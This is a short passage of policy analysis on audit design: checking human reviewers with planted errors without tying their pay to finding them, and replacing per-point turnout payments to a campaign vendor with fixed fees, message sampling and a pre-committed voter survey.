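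| Human review | Cases that reviewers approved, checked again from the full file | Results on planted errors | Reviewers missing many errors, or overriding many correct decisions | Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors |

Only human review clearly needs a minimum standard as well. A regulator can require that reviewers see the whole file and have a reasonable amount of time for each case. An agency could still meet that standard if a reviewer left the file open without reading it, so the planted errors are still needed as a check. If the agency uses the results of that check only to improve training and workloads, reviewers have less reason to hunt for the planted cases than if their pay depended on finding them.

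The council should stop paying the vendor for each percentage point of turnout. It could instead pay a fixed fee for contacting residents in every neighbourhood, read 300 random messages, and ask 400 randomly chosen voters why they voted. A survey of that size would estimate the share who felt pressured to within about five percentage points if most of those chosen replied.

Before the campaign began, the council would have to commit to running the survey and publishing it, because it would not yet have a result to protect.
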